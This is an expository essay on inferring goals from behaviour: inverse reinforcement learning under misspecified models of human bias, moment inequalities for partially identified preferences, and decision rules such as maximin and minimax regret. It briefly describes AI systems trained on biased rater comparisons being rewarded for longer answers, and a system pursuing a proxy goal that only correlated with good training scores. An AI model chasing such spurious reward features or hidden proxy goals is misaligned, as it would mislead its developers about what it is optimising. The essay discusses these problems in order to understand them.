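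If the observer knows the decision procedure, even bad decisions can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice does not reveal which is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from failed plans by assuming that agents plan a little, act and then plan again.

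### Learning the planner from data

The observer could try to learn the decision procedure from tasks where the objective is known, instead of listing possible procedures. Suppose the observer hires the machine's owner to run another machine and pays them a share of its known profits. If the owner also keeps that machine after it is worn, at a long-run loss, then short-sightedness explains their behaviour better than a fondness for old machines. This inference requires that the owner cares only about the money in the new job and makes decisions there the same way as with their own machine.

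Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, and five each had one bias: two kinds of present bias, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed logit choice.

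The researchers used a neural network as a planner that took a grid and a reward and produced a policy. They could also run it in reverse to find a reward that fitted an observed policy. They assumed throughout that an agent plans the same way in similar grids. In one method, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, they used no known rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

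Shah and colleagues scored each method by computing the best policy for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that policy earned. The table shows averages of their results.

| Planner | Five biased agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, agent assumed optimal | 86% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, agent assumed noisily optimal | 75% | 85% | 80% |
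| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, agent assumed near-optimal | 95% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best overall results, but mainly because it handled noise. For the biased agents without noise, it did barely better than assuming optimality with the same network, and worse than assuming near-optimality with an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that errors in the network's planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks could change this. The task may also have been forgiving, since an observer who finds the best square can do well on these grids even with the other rewards wrong.

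The random start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because choosing the method that predicted best would have meant choosing the worst rewards. For this start, Shah and colleagues adjusted the planner and rewards together without first training the network to imitate optimal agents. The inferred rewards were almost useless, yet the method predicted an optimal agent's moves in new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the optimal start.

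Known rewards help because they narrow down the possible planners. If the owner pursues profit when profit is the known objective, an observer who assumes the owner always plans in the same way can reject both the planner that minimises rewards and the one that ignores them. A planner that pursues known rewards and reverses unknown ones would still fit the owner's behaviour, but it needs an extra rule to tell the two kinds of reward apart. A preference for simplicity can therefore help once a few objectives are known, even though it fails without them.

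### Evidence other than choices

When several explanations fit an agent's choices, examining how it makes decisions can help to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls the bet. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. These objectives are opposites, yet either would explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer might be able to tell from the code whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what the variables stood for, and a label such as "chance of winning" could be misleading.

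Mu and colleagues used written reasoning in a similar way when they gave the bingo-cage problem to several versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 usually identified Bayes' rule as applicable but made algebra mistakes. Both faults lead to wrong answers, and the written reasoning helped to distinguish them. This evidence depends on the assumption that the written steps produced the answer.

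An observer can ask people which of their choices they regard as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the answers depend on how the question is asked and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. The answers are also behaviour, so a sufficiently perverse planner could explain them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or decision, which observation alone cannot supply. They infer that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

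Even a weak assumption of this kind can be useful. Suppose the machine's owner says that they want to make money and that they regret keeping worn machines. An observer who assumes only that people are right about such things more often than not has reason to doubt that the owner likes worn machines, and more reason to doubt that the owner is trying to lose money. But the owner's regret does not show how short-sighted they are, so the observer still needs other evidence to measure that bias.

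## What happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

An observer who cannot measure the owner's bias might assume there is none. For the earlier owner, who considers replacement in only 60% of periods, keeping a worn machine is worth 0.42, but an observer who assumes full attention will infer 1.45, with a standard error of about 0.03 after 10,000 decisions in each state. More data will narrow the estimate around the wrong value. An observer who allows for any level of attention from 60% to 100% will infer a range from 0.42 to 1.45, which is wide but includes the true value.

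Weakening the assumption therefore makes the inference less precise, and a false assumption can make it inaccurate. Every simple model of human behaviour is false to some degree, so the observer needs to know which of its errors do little harm.

### Which errors a model can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Suppose the observer assumes the model $f$ while the agent really follows $g$. An agent with reward $r$ then behaves according to $g(r)$, and the observer looks for a reward $\hat r$ that would produce the same behaviour under $f$. The model $f$ is robust to this error if

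$$f(\hat r)=g(r)\ \Rightarrow\ \hat r\equiv r\quad\text{for all } r \text{ and } \hat r,$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two rewards are equivalent for the observer's purpose. The definition also requires that $f$ can explain everything $g$ produces, and that it leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between rewards. The weaker kind requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Both apply only to the environment in which the observer watched the agent.

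The table shows which errors three common models can accommodate. The first logit model computes action values with the ordinary Bellman equation, as Bayesian IRL does. The second uses the smoothed Bellman equation, as Rust's model and maximum causal entropy IRL do.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is correct |
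| Logit, ordinary values | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level |
| Logit, smoothed values | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

An error in the assumed model can leave the observer's conclusions intact only if the predicted behaviour depends on some feature of the reward that the observer does not care about. For a logit agent, that feature is scale, since doubling every reward makes the agent more consistent but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the agent is noisier than the observer thinks, the inferred rewards will be too small but in the right proportions. Under exact optimality, the predicted behaviour does not depend on any such feature. The observer learns only which actions are best, so any change in the set of actions the agent takes changes the conclusion.

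The middle row guarantees only that the observer can treat the agent's most frequent action as its best one. Inattention can break this rule. If an owner considers replacement only half the time, and then replaces 83% of worn machines, he will replace about 42% overall. The observer will wrongly conclude that keeping them is better.

Confusing the two logit models can also break the rule. Suppose an agent can enter a room with one door that gives a reward of 1, or a room with three doors that each give a reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first room is better under the ordinary equation. Under the smoothed equation, the agent enters the second room 63% of the time, because three doors offer more chances of a favourable shock.

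### Small errors in the model

These results concern exact equivalence, but an observer might settle for a reward that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct optimal policies, but their later work found that this is not guaranteed.

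The full proofs are in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). They use a distance between rewards that ignores scale and any other change to the reward that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

The first theorem is that if a model is continuous, so that similar rewards lead to similar policies, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can lead the observer to infer the opposite of the true reward. Suppose one owner gets 0.002 for keeping any machine, another gets −0.002, and both get 0 for replacing it. Under logit choice, the first owner replaces 49.95% of machines and the second replaces 50.05%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the replacement rate is enough for the observer to mistake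 one owner for the other.

This counterexample uses agents who are almost indifferent. Their rewards are opposites by a measure that ignores scale, but neither agent would lose much if an adviser confused the two rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that such agents are unlikely, but show that requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not remove the problem, because adding the same large penalty to both rewards makes them bigger without changing either agent's choices.

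The theorem about discount factors holds even when the agent is not indifferent. Its proof relies on a toll and its advance payment cancelling at only one discount factor. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the owner's is 0.9. One reward function that exactly fits replacement rates of 10% and 50% at 0.89 pays −1,000 for replacing a worn machine, 448 for keeping a good one, −109 for keeping a worn one and 0 for replacing a good one. An owner with those rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 would do best to replace every machine in every period, because the error of 0.01 is multiplied by a toll of 1,000.

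The proof for transition probabilities uses a reward that depends on what happens next. Suppose keeping a good machine pays 503 if it lasts the period and −497 if it wears out. With a wear rate of 0.5, the average is 3. Swapping the two payments gives the same average, so the owner would behave in the same way. If the wear rate is 0.49, the average is 13 with the original payments and −7 with the swapped ones.

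If the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the true and inferred rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the error. Suppose we judge the inferred reward at some discount factor. Since the agent's and observer's discount factors differ, the one we choose must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the agent's, two agents with nearly opposite rewards can behave identically, and no single inferred reward can be close to both. If it differs from the observer's, two nearly opposite rewards can fit the data equally well under the observer's model. The same reasoning applies to transition probabilities.

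Every true reward has such a near-opposite, so the observer has to rule out strange rewards as well as strange agents. An anchor action, whose reward is known, does this. If the observer knows that replacing a machine has a reward of 0, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 gives rewards of 2.91 for keeping a good machine and 1.43 for keeping a worn one, compared with true values of 2.92 and 1.45. Getting the wear rate wrong by 0.01 also changes the inferred reward for keeping a good machine by only about 0.01.

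Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions on rewards that have a similar effect. The example with 503 and −497 is impossible if rewards can depend only on the state and action. Tolls are also impossible if only one transition carries a reward. These restrictions help only if the agent's actual rewards satisfy them.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a similar warning. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any set of recorded actions there is a way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads to a very wrong inferred reward.

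In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer records one choice. Suppose that people with one extreme reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias barely changes their behaviour overall, but it makes the extreme reward look like by far the best explanation of the choice. The example requires a bias that matches the data in advance, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

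Their positive result bounds the error. Let $\theta$ be the unknown numbers in the reward and $\hat\theta$ the observer's estimate. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies, averaged over the states the person visits. This measures how easily data could tell the policies apart. Then

$$E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as $\theta$ changes, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

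Hong and colleagues also show that $D$ is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The apparent contradiction with Skalse and Abate comes from the papers' different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique reward. Their condition also rules out tolls, because a toll changes the reward without changing any probability, which leaves no curvature in that direction.

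With two actions, the condition can hold only if the reward has a single unknown number. With more unknowns, two different rewards would give the same action probabilities, and the condition would require the reward halfway between them to make both actions more likely, which is impossible. The bounds on $D$ can also be very loose. In the example of the machine's owner, confusing discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 gives an upper bound of about 11, but the actual divergence is below 0.0001.

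The experiments are therefore important evidence. In all of them, the reward had one unknown number. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent chose between a nearby prize of 1 and a larger prize beyond some lava, and the observer had to infer the larger prize's size. The agents underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. In the game Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, the observer had to infer the pad's position from the flying of pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning. In every case, a small divergence between the assumed and actual policies went with a small error in the inferred reward.

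Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Inferring their objectives by assuming near-optimal play produced the largest errors. The errors shrank as the researchers mixed more of the imitation program's policy into the assumed model of behaviour.

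This is encouraging, but models don't usually improve as smoothly as they do when the correct answer is mixed in. Researchers usually refine a model of people by adding one bias at a time, and they may leave out another bias that had been offsetting it.

### When the wrong model is worse than no data

*Human irrationality*, the source of the earlier example of an optimist near a hole, tests larger errors. Its main experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The researchers simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random noise, at various strengths. They then measured the probability an observer assigned to the true reward function after watching the agent.

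When the observer knew exactly how the agent departed from rationality, seven of the eight kinds of departure could, at some strength, make the agent's choices more informative than perfect rationality did. The researchers picked the most informative strength for each kind, so this does not mean that a typical bias helps. They also found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, where the observer had to choose among four possible rewards.

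| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so inferring its reward from its behaviour was only 25% accurate, no better than guessing. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

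The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the observer assumed noisy rationality but the agent had some other bias, the observer's conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the distant reward is not much larger.

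The measure used in these tests penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an inference that scores poorly can still lead to good driving. With a different method of inference, the reward learned from the seven-step driver had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward (1 would mean the same direction). A car using this learned reward still achieved a normalised return of 0.86, compared with 0.94 and 0.98 for the rewards learned from the other two drivers.

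The observer may not need the exact model. In many of the random environments, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results support modelling the largest known bias even when its strength is uncertain.

### Assuming the wrong options

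An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

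One simulation of this problem used four grids with a goal and patches of lava. A person demonstrated the best route they knew of, and a robot inferred their reward while assuming a different set of possible routes. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row covers 24 trials, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
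|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the error often made no difference to the robot's route. A negative loss means the robot happened to do better with the wrong assumption.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the original and swapped versions are equally likely and the person would choose the same route from either set of options. That result gives little reassurance when the mistake always goes in one direction, as it would if shoppers regularly overlooked plain packets.

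A few very large losses account for most of the average loss in the last row, where the largest was 24.7. They can occur when the person's route is the worst of all those the robot assumes were available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys. A more realistic bias led to a loss of 0.67. The person took "goal" to mean the end of the journey, so they ignored a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

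Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst case less likely. But this can still lead to mistakes, as in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had considered an option they had not noticed.

### Learning from comparisons of answers

Developers of AI systems rely on a similar model when they train a system on human judgements. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward to many such choices by assuming that

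$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(A)-r(B)]}},$$

which is logit choice between two options, and train the system to give answers with high rewards. Freedman and colleagues treat comparisons and demonstrations as cases of the same inference. With comparisons, the developers know which answers the rater saw, though not what the rater noticed about them.

Some errors in this model are harmless. If all raters are equally noisier than expected, only the scale of the rewards changes. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their total number of wins. That ranking is correct as long as an answer wins more often the larger its advantage, even if the raters' mistakes do not follow the logit formula.

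The logit model can rank answers incorrectly when raters compare only some pairs. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1, and C is better than B by 2, but C is technical and raters' errors are four times as large when they judge it. They choose A over B 73% of the time and C over B only 62% of the time. From these rates, the model estimates that A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 0.5, so it ranks A above C. The developers could discover the mistake by asking raters to compare A with C. The model predicts that raters will choose C 38% of the time, but they would choose it 56% of the time.

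A consistent bias is harder to detect. Suppose one answer's quality is 0.5 lower than another's, but its extra length sways raters as much as an increase of 1 in quality would. Raters will choose it 62% of the time. If length has the same effect in every comparison, the logit model will fit perfectly, but it will count length as part of the reward, and a system trained on that reward will be rewarded for writing longer answers. To find the bias, the developers would need separate evidence of quality, such as questions for which they already know how good each answer is.

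## Estimating, predicting and deciding when only a set is known

An observer who allows for several possible errors in the agent's choices usually ends up with a set of objectives instead of one. To use that set, the observer must estimate it from limited data, work out what it implies for new situations, and decide what to do when the objectives in it call for different actions.

### Estimating the range

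How much shoppers dislike driving to a supermarket matters for zoning and public transport. A full model would have to cover every shop and every basket of goods. Kline and colleagues describe how Katz avoided this in 2007 by comparing each shopper's trip with buying the same basket at another shop. The shopper's payoff is the enjoyment of the basket, minus the bill, minus $\theta$ for each hour of driving. The enjoyment cancels, which leaves only the differences in the bill and the driving time.

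Suppose that shoppers could have saved £2 on average by driving 15 minutes further, but did not. Then $\theta$ is at least £8 an hour. Suppose also that they drove 10 minutes further than the nearest shop and saved £3 on average by doing so. Then $\theta$ is at most £18 an hour. If $m$ is the money saved at the more distant shop and $t$ is the extra driving time in hours, the two conditions are

$$E[\theta\,t_{\text{rejected}}-m_{\text{rejected}}]\ge0,\qquad E[m_{\text{accepted}}-\theta\,t_{\text{accepted}}]\ge0.$$

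Economists call these moment inequalities, because they restrict averages. A shopper may misjudge prices on any one trip, provided that such errors average out.

If shoppers differ in how much they dislike driving, the observer must calculate a limit for each shopper and then average the limits. Suppose one shopper drives an extra 30 minutes to save £3, and another drives an extra 6 minutes to save £2. Their costs are at most £6 and £20 an hour, so the average cost is at most £13. Dividing the total saving by the total time would give a limit of £8.33, which is too low if the true costs are £5 and £19, because their average is £12. People who mind driving least drive furthest, so dividing the totals gives them the most weight.

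This made a large difference to Katz's results for Massachusetts. The estimated cost of driving was $240 an hour with a standard choice model, in a region where the median wage was $17. With the inequalities, it was $4 assuming all shoppers had the same cost and $14 allowing their costs to differ. Kline and colleagues find $14 the most plausible, partly because it is close to the median wage.

Moment inequalities can also replace the calculation of an optimal plan. Wal-Mart could have opened its stores in far too many orders for anyone to compare them all. Thomas Holmes compared the actual order only with orders that swap the opening dates of two stores. Profits after the later date are the same either way, so each comparison covers only a few years. He used these comparisons to estimate how much Wal-Mart saves by placing stores close to its distribution centres.

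### The range and the uncertainty about it

In the example, the identified set runs from £8 to £18 an hour if the averages are exact. Real averages come from samples, so the observer tests each value of $\theta$ and keeps those that the data do not reject. At £7 an hour, the first average is −£0.25. If its standard error is also £0.25, the violation could easily be due to chance, so the observer keeps £7 in the set.

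Suppose the estimated limits of £8 and £18 each have a standard error of about £1. A confidence region of £6.40 to £19.60 will contain the true value in at least 95% of samples. To contain the whole identified set that often, the region must be slightly wider, about £6 to £20, because sampling error could cut off either end. With more data, both regions shrink towards £8 to £18 but no further.

Kline and colleagues report Guido Imbens and Charles Manski's finding that a region designed to contain the true value 95% of the time may do so only 90% of the time when the set's lower and upper limits coincide. In that case, sampling error will also put the estimated lower limit above the estimated upper limit in about half of all samples, leaving the estimated set empty. With many inequalities, the estimated set tends to be too narrow, because the tightest limits are often those that chance has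 made too tight.

A false model can also produce a narrow set. If running costs follow a curve, for instance, very few straight lines may fit between the limits the data place on those costs. The observer would then report a precise estimate of a constant slope, which the curve does not have.

### Predicting from the set

The observer computes a forecast for every objective in the set and reports the range. In the example, a new road that saves 12 minutes a trip is worth between £1.60 and £3.60 to an average shopper.

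When the objective has several parts, the observer must keep track of which combinations fit the choices. For the machine's owner, a reward of $c$ for replacing a worn machine fitted only if the reward for keeping a good one was $2.92-0.45c$. If $c$ is between 0 and 5, the forecast replacement rate for good machines that never wear out is between 5.1% and 34%. Someone who knew only the separate ranges of the two rewards might combine 2.92 with a $c$ of 5, which does not fit the choices. That would widen the forecast needlessly, and could even produce a range for a prediction that is the same throughout the set, such as the effect of a fixed subsidy.

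Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this approach to an AI system whose objective is known but whose beliefs are not. They ask what the system will do after an outside change. They assume that it maximises expected utility according to some causal model of the world and that it is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

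In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half of them with treatment 0. Doctors then give everyone a second drug that produces that blood pressure. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond, so the AI system may believe anything about them. It may expect treatment 1 to cure between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's expected cure rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points below treatment 0's to 80 points above it, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

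In general, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the best it could do is worse than the worst the other could do. Let $q$ be the share of patients who already have the new blood pressure, and let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be their recovery rates with the two treatments. If the system has no other information about individual patients, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

$$q\,y_1>q\,y_0+1-q.$$

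With recovery rates of 100% and 50%, $q$ must be above two thirds. Whatever the recovery rates, it must be above a half. Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range of possible values of $q$, and weaker assumptions widen it.

| What the observer assumes | Possible advantage of treatment 1, as the system sees it |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about the original environment are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
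| Those beliefs are within 0.1 of the truth | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Nothing links the system's measure to recorded recovery | −1 to 1 |
| The system knows that blood pressure will work differently, but the observer does not know what change it expects | −1 to 1 |

The last two ranges include every possible value, so past behaviour gives no information about the choice in those cases. Bellot and colleagues prove that the last result holds for any data. The fourth row is more troubling for AI safety, because a system that scores well in training may be pursuing something that was only correlated with a good score.

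### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a council can build a road that saves shoppers 12 minutes per trip, at a cost of £2 per trip. The road is worthwhile if shoppers value an hour at more than £10, but the data are consistent with any value from £8 to £18.

Maximin chooses the policy whose worst result is best. A policy's regret under each possible objective is how far it falls short of the best policy available under that objective. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows the net benefit per trip at the two ends of the range, where the extremes occur.

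| Policy | An hour is worth £8 | An hour is worth £18 | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the road | −£0.40 | £1.60 | −£0.40 | £0.40 |
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 | £1.60 |

The maximin choice is to do nothing, because building might lose 40p, while the minimax regret choice is to build, because doing nothing might forgo £1.60. Maximin takes no account of how much the road could gain, so the maximin choice would still be to do nothing if the possible gain were £100.

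### When to restrict people's options

The council knows that it wants to help shoppers but not how much they value time. A government that considers limiting people's choices also has to worry about their mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski write the regret of a policy as an average over people with different utilities $u$:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_u P(u)\sum_i\,[u^*-u(i)]\,P(i\text{ chosen}\mid u),$$

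where $u^*$ is the utility of the person's best option. Each term multiplies the cost of a mistake by how often people make it. Evidence that people often choose badly is therefore not enough to justify a restriction. Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document mistakes than to measure what they cost.

One of their examples is the age at which people may draw a pension. A higher age prevents short-sighted people from retiring too soon, but it hurts people who have good reason to stop working, such as poor health. Suppose that 40% of workers retire early when they can, and that everyone who waits is right to wait. A worker loses 4 by retiring early by mistake, and 10 by being forced to work when they should have retired.

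If all the early retirees are right, a ban has an average regret of 4 and free choice has none. If all of them are mistaken, free choice has an average regret of 1.6 and the ban has none. The records of who retires are the same in both cases. Minimax regret favours free choice, and a ban would do better only if more than 71% of early retirees were mistaken. If the two regret figures were swapped, minimax regret would favour the ban.

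The best menu does not always grow as people make fewer mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski show this with three shops at positions 0.5, 1 and 1.6 along a road, and three shoppers who live at −0.5, 1 and 2. A shopper's loss is the square of the distance travelled. Shoppers choose by the logit rule, and a number $q$ measures their rationality. Choices are random when $q$ is zero, and mistakes become rarer as it rises. The planner treats the randomness as error and decides which shops to allow. The best menus for these locations are as follows.

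| Degree of rationality, $q$ | Shops that the planner should allow |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Middle only |
| 0.16 to 0.28 | Left and middle |
| 0.28 to 2.4 | Left and right |
| Above 2.4 | All three |

(The paper's text gives different thresholds, which do not follow from the locations it states.) The middle shop is the safest single choice for people who choose almost at random, because it is not very far from anyone. At moderate levels of rationality, its main effect is to draw the outer two shoppers away from the shops that suit them, and the middle shopper loses little by going elsewhere. When shoppers rarely make mistakes, adding it back helps the middle shopper and seldom draws the others away from their best shops.

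To find the best menu, the planner would need to know the shoppers' preferences and how often they err. Manski and Sheshinski think planners rarely know this much, and recommend that economists stop looking for the optimal restriction and use criteria such as minimax regret instead. They do not apply such criteria to people who make mistakes, so their paper makes a stronger case against confident paternalism than for any particular alternative.

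### Learning to act without learning the reward

As described earlier, Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner who doesn't know the reward can perform about as well as an expert by matching the expert's feature totals, whatever weights the reward puts on those features. This is a worst-case guarantee, like those behind maximin and minimax regret, but it is relative to the expert's performance, so the learner may do poorly if the expert does.

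Researchers often find such a policy by treating the problem as a game. One player looks for a reward under which the learner does much worse than the expert, and the other improves the learner's policy under that reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that keep each player's accumulated shortfall over $K$ rounds on the order of $\sqrt K$. The average shortfall per round falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

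When the learner has to act in a new environment, matching the old totals may be impossible or undesirable. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort the alternatives into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimise the largest regret over all the rewards that fit, and a third group minimises the average regret under a prior.

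Minimising the largest regret requires a limit on the size of the rewards. In the machine example, $c$ could be any number, so once good machines stop wearing out, every policy has unlimited regret for an owner who starts with a worn machine. Researchers have kept rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that nobody knows how this choice biases the result.

A learner can also ask for more information. In assistance models, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine stays uncertain about the reward and may act, ask or wait. Suppose the council thinks £8 and £18 are equally likely. Building the road has an expected benefit of 60p a trip. If the council could learn the true value first, it would build only when the value was £18, for an expected benefit of 80p a trip. A survey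 that revealed the value would therefore be worth up to 20p a trip.

When the aim is to make a decision, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change that decision. A survey that distinguished £15 from £18 would tell the council more about shoppers but would not change its decision. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to requests for demonstrations. When the aim is a good policy, it selects demonstrations to reduce the learner's expected regret rather than to learn the reward for its own sake.

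### Would a prior be better?

Critics can object that this approach removes arbitrary assumptions from the estimate but brings them back in the decision. Maximin and minimax regret led to opposite choices about the road, and the data do not determine which rule to use. The choice under minimax regret can also change when an irrelevant option is added. Suppose the council could instead replace the local shop with a distant one that saves £4.40 a trip but takes 18 minutes longer to reach. This would gain £2 a trip if an hour is worth £8 and lose £1 if it is worth £18. The largest regrets become £2.40 for the road, £2 for doing nothing and £2.60 for the distant shop. Adding the distant shop therefore changes the council's choice from building the road to doing nothing, even though the shop itself is not chosen.

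The council can avoid this problem with a prior. It would assign probabilities to the possible values of time and choose the policy with the highest expected benefit, so an extra option could never change how the others compare. A prior can also include existing knowledge, such as local wages. Kline and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach".

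The usual reply is that data can never correct the prior within the identified set. Unlimited data would show that an hour is worth between £8 and £18, but the probabilities inside that range would still depend on the prior. A prior that seems neutral may also favour one decision. If every value from £8 to £18 an hour is equally likely, the average is £13. If every number of minutes per pound is equally likely over the same range, the average is about £11.70. If a road costs £2.50 a trip, it is worth building under the first prior but not under the second.

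Lazzati and Metelli find the same problem with rewards. Suppose an agent can enter a room with one prize or a room with three, and each prize is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1. Before anyone has watched the agent, this prior gives a 75% probability that the second room is better. They construct a prior that favours no policy in the original environment, but it may favour some policies in a new one. They also prove that minimising average regret amounts to planning for the average reward, because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

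For an agent that follows the smoothed logit model, the average reward under Lazzati and Metelli's prior is the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, up to scale. This reward earlier failed to predict any response to a better machine. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on simulated grids where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. Although the prior was designed to be neutral between policies, the resulting policies largely tried to repeat the expert's actions. That makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to get somewhere.

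Manski and Sheshinski accept expected welfare under a prior as one reasonable criterion, alongside maximin and minimax regret. The case for it is strongest when the prior summarises evidence. Without such evidence, the council can still work out how confident it would need to be that the higher value of time is correct. If an hour is worth either £8 or £18, the £2 road has a positive expected benefit whenever the probability of £18 is above 20%. Two councillors who put that probability at 30% and 90% should therefore both vote for the road, even though they disagree about shoppers.
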